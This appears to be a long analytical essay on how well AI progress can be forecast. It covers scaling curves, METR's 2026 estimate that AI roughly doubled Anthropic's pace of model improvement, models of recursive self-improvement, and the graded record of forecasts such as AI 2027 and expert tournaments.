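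Doubling the compute is too small a step to show which formula is right. Suppose a run started at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, has just reached 40%, and has B = 1. If we draw a straight line with the same slope at that point, the two forecasts are:

| Compute, compared with now | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 10 times | 56% | 63% |
| 100 times | 60% | 86% |

A developer deciding whether to spend 100 times as much would need to know which curve applies, but data from spending up to twice as much would hardly help. By contrast, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with 1/10,000 of its compute.

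Researchers have predicted reinforcement learning results over a wider range in games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted laws in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax, that held for up to 100 times more compute. Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, were much easier to predict than the average score. In Craftax, though, the best model size didn't grow steadily with the compute budget. It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models, because the models studied were of a different kind.

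### Three kinds of surprise

A new ability can surprise people because a gradual improvement crosses a threshold, because developers adopt a new training method, or because nobody had thought to test for it. Better statistics help mainly with the first kind of surprise.

Evaluators can mark each step separately, ask more questions and test more sizes of model. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, they need about 3,000 attempts to be reasonably sure of seeing a success, by the rule of three. Ruan and colleagues note that earlier studies often had only about five models across a huge range of compute, so a steep but smooth curve could look like a jump. If all the models still score at chance, fine-tuning may give some warning. These methods can show that a long task is getting closer to being feasible, but not exactly when it will be.

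In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 introduced many people to models trained to reason before answering. A curve fitted to earlier models could not have predicted the resulting improvement, even with more test questions, because those models lacked that training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, discusses reasoning models separately and links their skill at multi-step tasks to reinforcement learning and to searching for solutions while they answer. Researchers can fit new curves once a new method has produced some results, as they are now doing for reinforcement learning. From a longer record of the whole field, they may also learn how often such breaks in the trend occur, though probably not when the next one will come.

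More precise scores on existing tests don't reveal abilities that those tests don't cover. Wei and colleagues thought that nobody knew the full range of tasks that language models could do from a prompt, because developers had not explicitly trained them for those tasks. For example, GPT-3 came out in 2020, but researchers didn't report until 2022 that it could reason step by step when simply told to, without worked examples. To find such abilities, evaluators have to try more varied tasks, bring in people with different expertise and watch how people use a model after its release. They can then write a test for any ability they find and run it on older models, which may have had the ability all along.

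## How far can a trend in AI progress be extended?

Forecasters can measure the overall pace of progress and project it forward, even when they can't predict which ability will appear next. This works fairly well for many technologies, and statisticians can estimate how large the error will be. Projecting progress is harder for AI because the pace has probably changed since 2024, and AI systems now help to develop their successors.

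### How large is the error for an ordinary technology?

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies. Their simplest model is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. Taking logarithms turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line.

To make a forecast, we average the past yearly changes to estimate the drift and then extend the line from the latest cost. The variance of the forecast error, meaning its average square, is

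K²(τ + τ²/m)

Here K² is the variance of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of data.

The first part, K²τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance K², and these variances add up. The second part, K²τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. The same error is added to the forecast every year, so after τ years the total error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large.

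For a forecast ten years ahead, 5 years of data give a variance of 30K², and 30 years of data give about 13K². Even an endless record would leave a variance of 10K², because nobody can predict future shocks. If K is 0.1, so that a typical shock moves the cost by about 10%, the 95% range with 5 years of data runs from about a third of the forecast cost to three times it. With 30 years of data, the range is about half to double.

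Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows one year's shock to affect the next. They tested it by making forecasts from past dates using only earlier data, and found that the model described the size of the forecast errors well.

The formula assumes constant drift. If the drift changes, extra years of old data make the forecast look more certain while pulling it towards the outdated rate.

### Three growth rates from one table

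METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times for the time horizon of leading AI models, depending on where the fit begins.

| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 13 times |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 48 times |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 300 times |

If a system has a one-hour horizon, its successor two years later would have a horizon of 13 hours at the slowest rate and 300 hours (more than seven working weeks) at the fastest.

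If the drift never changed, we should use the longest record. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a two-year forecast has a variance of about 2.6K² with seven years of data and 4K² with two. But if growth really sped up in 2024 and continues at the new rate, the forecast from the 2019 fit will be too low by a factor of about 23.

Testing more models may not make the estimated trend more precise. If progress follows a random walk, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values, so twenty models released over two years give no better estimate than two models released two years apart. More models do help if the scatter comes mainly from measurement errors around a steady line. An ordinary straight-line fit assumes this, so its margin of error may be too narrow.

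The fastest rate might also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A developer that raises this share from 1% to 50% gets fifty times as much computing for reinforcement learning without buying more chips, but can't do so again. The predicted slowdown isn't visible in METR's November plot, where a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year, but a line fitted to several years of data would take a while to show it.

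### Telling a trend break from noise

Suppose we have five years of data from before a suspected break and two from after it. If K is the size of a typical yearly shock, the difference between the two estimated drifts has a standard error of K√(1/5 + 1/2), or about 0.84K. The estimates would have to differ by about 1.6K before we could be 95% confident of a break. That threshold applies only if we chose the date of the break in advance. Someone who tests every month as a possible break will probably find one that looks convincing by chance.

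A curve with a bend fits past data at least as well as a straight line because it has more adjustable numbers. Epoch AI therefore compared several curves by how well they predicted data it hadn't used to fit them. A curve that is more flexible than necessary tends to do badly on this test because it has also fitted the noise. Three of the four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, including Epoch's index and METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI thinks the cause was models trained to reason before answering.

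Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, came out several months later. April 2024 is approximate because the scores are noisy and a few models can shift the best-fitting date.

Evidence that a trend has accelerated isn't enough to predict how it will continue. A line with one bend continues at its new rate, whereas a hyperbola keeps getting steeper and reaches infinity on a definite date. The two can look similar over a couple of years of data.

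Further breaks are possible. If they came at random, once every two years on average, the chance of no break in the next year would be 61%, and the chance of none in the next two years would be 37%. Nobody has seen enough breaks in AI progress to know the real frequency.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In 2026, METR looked for a trend break using Anthropic's internal data. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff worked at the company to find out how much AI was speeding up research and development (R&D) there. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied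 free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

METR received test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code volumes and internal surveys, according to its own list, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason.

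METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the analysis. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic gained about as much on benchmarks in that year as in the two years before it.

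METR also made a broader judgement that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also reflects evidence that METR couldn't publish and doubts about the index. Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the project agreed with the conclusion.

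The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can usually score. Progress on messier work may be slower, and Naam found much shorter horizons in workplace data from OpenAI and Google.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounts for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and has made few fully independent contributions so far.

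### Why the staff surveys say little

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Infobae explains that people answered with little effort, and that a gain for one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

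METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size, question wording and range of answer options. METR's own research on programmers had also shown that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used the amount of code written to try to estimate how much coding agents have increased researchers' output. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa argues that if each line is as useful as before, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output.

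In the simplest of these models, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If other work used to take half of researchers' time, even instant coding could only double their output, and they would only need twice as much code. An eightfold increase in useful code would mean that other work had taken no more than an eighth of their time, or that they had found ways to replace some of it with code. The extra code may also be less useful. One reader replied to Kwa that his team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

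### Other explanations for the acceleration

The ratio of 1.9 depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's chart, gives the current trend as about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15. If a normal pace for Anthropic were 20 points a year and it had started unusually slowly, the acceleration relative to that pace would be only 1.45. METR lists an unusually slow start as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. When it included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

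The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated Epoch's index by company and found that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's growth rate roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the first, one might expect the leading score to have sped up twice, but it hasn't. Nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic was just catching up, having benefited from large-scale reasoning training about a year later than OpenAI.

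This explanation fits the public scores well, but METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration rests partly on redacted evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't examine. If Anthropic was catching up, its growth should settle at the new rate, whereas increasing help from AI could speed it up again. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further but didn't consider them conclusive.

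A single large improvement can also look like faster growth. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year and then rises by 29. We would expect another 29 points next year if the growth rate has nearly doubled, but only 15 if one unusually good model added 14 points once. Dprkay thinks a jump alone can't explain METR's data, but a jump with Claude Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well.

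The trend also depends on which tests are used to measure it. Anthropic's index has sometimes shown a different pattern from Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Todd considers coding and agent tasks more relevant to whether AI can speed up its own development.

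### More researchers, or more computers?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggest spending and other inputs as another explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but developers also need staff, data and compute for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, focuses on the compute for experiments. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

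progress in software ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

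Whether this contradicts METR depends on what would have happened without AI. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, we could credit AI with that part of the gain too. For a forecast, it matters more that the growth required both extra compute and faster researchers. A company that ran short of chips would lose much of the benefit of the speedup.

### When outsiders can't see the evidence

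METR's full report was about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material. It also warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

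Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to reproduce it and increase the risks that concerned METR. His argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping those causes secret.

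The disagreement persisted even with the data. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing all of it would let others test those interpretations but might not produce a precise answer.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much an estimate of AI progress can depend on access to private information. The public version said that AI was not yet making research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version couldn't tell whether the speedup was 1.2 or 1.97.

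METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

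Outsiders also see new models later. The three most recent models in METR's analysis finished training between July and October 2026, and Anthropic had released none of them when the study came out. An earlier Anthropic estimate, made without some of these models, was 1.7 instead of 1.9. Nostalgebraist says the acceleration is visible in public scores too, but those scores are less complete and arrive later. A study of one company also can't show whether its rivals have sped up by the same amount.

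### When a technology speeds up its own development

Many technologies follow a learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20% and production doubles every two years, the cost falls by 20% every two years. Cheaper products may sell faster and so speed up the fall, but a product such as a solar panel can't design its successor, so improvements still depend on people, whose number grows slowly.

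AI systems can do some of the research that produces better AI systems, so a gain in capability may bring the next gain sooner. If it does, what Farmer and Lafond call the drift, the average rate of progress, depends on the level of capability already reached. A favourable shock then also speeds up later progress, so forecast errors can grow much faster than their formula predicts.

Using a technology to improve itself doesn't always speed up progress. Engineers have long used computers to design computer chips, yet chips improved at a fairly regular pace for decades. One reason progress may not speed up is that researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each discovery can make the next one harder.

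In an invented example, AI does all the research, and the first doubling of its efficiency takes 12 months. After each doubling, the same computers can do twice as much research. The time the next doubling takes depends on how much harder the remaining problems are.

| Extra difficulty after each doubling | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 4th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
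| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2.5 times | 15 months | 18.8 months | 23.4 months |

In the top row, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, this pattern implies infinitely many doublings within 48 months, so something outside the model would have to stop the process. In the bottom row, AI still helps, but progress slows down.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues have modelled whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, and METR discussed the question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). We can't tell from a doubled pace at one company, because AI could give a large one-time boost in any row of the table. We would need to know how much harder the next improvements are and how much research AI adds as it gets better.

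In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to have doubled. She works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently the developer uses it. If each used to contribute half of the progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency gains have to become three times as fast for overall progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally for these gains, so without extra experiment compute, the pace of gains grows only as the square root of labour productivity. Labour would therefore have to be four to nine times as productive. She suggests that the current figure may be about ten,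 because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

That figure is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in polls, but METR thought those polls were very weak evidence, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain. The figure also falls quickly if the company has bought more compute for experiments. If efficiency gains have tripled and experiment compute has also tripled relative to its earlier trend, labour needs to be only three times as productive instead of nine times.

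Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies AI far beyond human ability within a year. That forecast holds only if AI's contribution keeps growing faster than the problems get harder, as in the top row of the table. METR's result doesn't establish that it will, but it makes it hard to defend a forecast based only on the slower rate before 2024.

### What could slow it down?

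A shortage of compute for experiments could stop the acceleration. In the invented example, suppose research labour doubles each time but compute for experiments stays fixed. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, research then becomes only about 1.46 times as productive. If the problems also become 1.5 times harder, the next doubling takes 12.3 months instead of 9.

Some steps in AI development take just as long however fast the researchers work. If a development cycle has one month of research and two months of training, making the research ten times faster shortens the cycle from 3 months to 2.1. Developers can run more experiments in parallel, but they may need the result of one to choose the next.

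People may also remain a bottleneck in choosing what to study and checking the results. AI has improved most on tasks that a computer can grade, and in METR's November tests it was much weaker at designing useful new evaluations. A company can save time by checking less, but missed mistakes may waste later experiments.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would seriously limit Anthropic over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a shortage of either that hardly affects progress next year could still limit it in five years.

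## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Besides extending trends, forecasters use surveys, contests and detailed scenarios, and we already know how some of their predictions turned out. Many benchmark scores have risen faster than expected, but some predicted products and job losses came late or not at all, and forecasters' dates for human-level AI have moved both earlier and later. The popular claim that AI moves faster than people expect, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists among the things that make AI's risks worse, is therefore only partly true.

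### Dates for human-level AI

The most ambitious forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Armstrong and Sotala (2015) studied old AGI predictions and found that people tended to expect it in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they made the prediction. For example, someone who predicted this in 1970 expected AGI by 1995 at the latest.

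This finding comes from a small set of data, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. More recent forecasts don't fit it, because the expected wait has become much shorter. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers' median date for even odds of machines outperforming people at every task was 2060, 38 years away. A year later it was 2047, 24 years away. On Metaculus, a platform that combines many people's predictions, the median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so the wait shrank from about 50 years to about seven.

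Nobody can check these dates yet, but such large revisions suggest the earlier answers were not very reliable. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and gave researchers a good reason to change their minds. The wording of the question had an even larger effect than the year between surveys. In the 2023 survey, the median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap in one place to the time it takes to put AI to use in the economy and in another to the wording, but they don't estimate how much each contributes.

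Forecast dates have sometimes moved later, as the Metaculus median did during 2025 even though benchmark scores kept rising. This can be reasonable, because someone who expected a score to rise from 72% to 85% and saw it reach only 75% has learned that progress is slower than they thought.

### Contests with known results

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted AI scores up to four years ahead. They expected the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it was about 50%.

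A larger tournament followed in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes. On four of them, all about AI, the participants had given low probabilities to what happened.

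| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so giving a low probability to something that happens isn't necessarily a mistake. Here, though, all four events happened. Multiplying the probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but this assumes the outcomes were independent. They weren't, because an advance that makes models better at reasoning can raise all these scores at once. A forecaster who missed one such advance would get all four questions wrong, so the results are closer to one large error than to four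 separate ones.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert said $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The forecasters were therefore not pessimistic about technology in general.

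Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two very simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change works well for both, so its accuracy here doesn't show that it's a good way to forecast AI. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

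The institute also surveys a standing panel of experts. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. That assumption makes the date earlier. For example, someone who sees an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, with half of that chance before 2050, would answer 2050 but think there is only a 40% chance of AGI by then. The institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is only weak evidence that 2050 is too late, because a model can do well on benchmarks long before it can do most jobs.

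### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* tells a detailed story of AI development from 2025 to the end of 2027. Its dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when he and his co-authors began writing. Co-author Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that each detail added to such a scenario makes the whole story less likely to come true, but also gives readers something definite to check.

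In early 2026 the authors checked the first year themselves. These are some of the results from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
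| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the authors estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at nearly all mental work) during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At the slower pace, dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.

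The 65% figure depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging first within categories such as revenue and compute, and then across the categories, gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, mainly because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, where growth was mostly on schedule. By July 2026, the estimate of the pace was about 75%.

The benchmark prediction was much further off than the average. It was for a gain of 13 points on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the actual gain was 2.5. In a separate survey, forecasters predicted a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual best was 81%. Flawed questions in the benchmark probably held the scores down, but forecasting a score includes predicting the effect of those flaws.

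The time-horizon result shows why forecasters need to keep an exact record of what they predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the *AI 2027* model. But the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and the horizon grew only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. Comparing growth with the published graph is the fairer test of what readers were told in 2025, while comparing it with the model's output is a better test of the model.

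AI 2027's authors judged that most of its non-numerical predictions were on schedule. For example, AI 2027 predicted that assistants that could order food or add up expenses in a spreadsheet would appear in mid-2025 but struggle to attract users, while programming agents caught on. This was a good prediction. Others were easier, and the authors say that one passage about how developers train models was already true when they published it. They may also have been lenient in grading their own work, although they published a spreadsheet of the numerical results for others to check.

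### When people expected too much

Some well-known predictions about AI at work were far too optimistic. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year, but it had none in 2020. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ them. Software did become good at finding some diseases in scans, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the result.

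These are the opinions of two prominent people, and we remember them partly because they were so wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often forecasters in general overestimate AI. They show that someone can be roughly right about what a system will do in a test and still be wrong about the job.

In 2025, forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores but, in the same survey, predicted only about half of the combined revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical use. Revenue can grow quickly when many people find a product useful for part of their work, even if it replaces almost nobody, so someone who forecasts revenue correctly may still be wrong about jobs.

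### The forecasts of 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their predicted dates several times since *AI 2027*. In December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their old one had, partly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025).

Forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August the forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier still and said they felt somewhat more confident.

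Then METR published its study of Anthropic. The study's figures imply that AI has sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.7 (the doubled pace divided by the 1.2 expected without AI). Less than three months earlier, the model's estimated chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which predicted the fastest progress. Five days after METR's publication, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported in response that all its authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers and no AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030.

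Zvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But six weeks before METR's study, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi argues that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, but he also worries that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

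The size of the August model's error depends on whether METR is right. METR would not be surprised if the overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3, in which case AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2. Forecasters are checking this prediction against an estimate for which Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so the outcome is much less firm than a benchmark score or a company's revenue.

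*AI 2027* also included predictions for 2026, and the results so far are mixed. It predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figure that reality is five months ahead of the scenario. Their factor of 1.7 covers all AI progress, including the part from larger training runs, so software research alone must have sped up by more than that.

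Revenue is also ahead of the scenario, which had the leading company taking in $55 billion a year by 2026. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Zvi in *AI #190*. At that rate, it would take in about $67 billion a year.

Time horizons are probably behind the forecast. A central version of the forecasting model projected an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. METR measured about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. If that figure doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 24 hours by December.

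### Why the record is hard to read

If AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, forecasts of 2027 will have failed, but we won't know for decades whether forecasts of 2050 were any good. If it does arrive in 2027, someone whose median was 2050 may reply that they had given 2027 a small chance. We would need many forecasts by the same person to judge that claim, but AGI can arrive only once. Most other long-range questions are also open, and the next batch from the 2022 tournament won't have answers until 2030.

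Forecasting platforms also need questions that someone can settle, so they replace "AGI" with a list of tests that a system has to pass. Passing these tests is usually easier than doing most human work, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes the platforms' forecast dates earlier than those in expert surveys. They add that when people bet money, long-range questions tie it up for years, and wealthy participants with a stake in AI companies might try to move the price.

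Even a definite question can be hard to settle. In a 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them said 81% and another quarter only 30%. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of these problems, the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof holds, the problem was solved 14 years before the deadline. Whether that counts as AI solving it depends on how much of the work Alpoge did and on the exact wording of the question.

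Definitions also change between forecasts. Kokotajlo's April median was for an automated coder, while his November median was for a superhuman AI researcher, which is a harder goal. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. A reader who calls all of these "AGI" could easily misjudge how far the forecasts moved.

Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence if they share inputs. Lifland and colleagues used several methods in November, and most of them put the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. But the methods relied heavily on METR's estimate and on Anthropic's own figures for how much AI helps its staff. If those figures are too high, nearly all the dates are too early. Sarma and colleagues find it significant that surveys, platforms and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates,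 and they call these methods independent. The methods differ, but the people using them read the same news about the same models, so they could all make the same mistake.

Few outsiders have tested the most influential forecasting models. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which estimated how much computing power would match the human brain and gave a median date for AGI of around 2050. Analysts who put newer data into such models get about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and small changes in some assumptions can move the result by decades. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test these models the way others test climate and economic models. Their own review also needs some checking, because language models wrote most of the first draft, though the human authors checked and revised it.

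### Making forecasts easier to check

Forecasters can break a distant prediction into smaller ones that come due sooner, so that readers can notice a forecast going wrong before its final date. Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but objects that it was vague and didn't say what should happen first. The post proposes a more exact definition and describes what progress up to 2027 would have to look like. It put the chance of the prediction coming true by that definition at about 6%.

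However, success on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found essentially no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. Short-range results are better for testing specific steps in an argument than for deciding whom to believe about 2100.

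Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts of what will happen if a government or company takes a certain action. A minister could compare forecasts of an event with and without a new law to see whether the law would make it more or less likely, which a single forecast of 20% wouldn't show. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast is conditional in a limited way, since it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments do slow development and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Conditional forecasts leave even fewer cases to score, because the conditions often don't come true.

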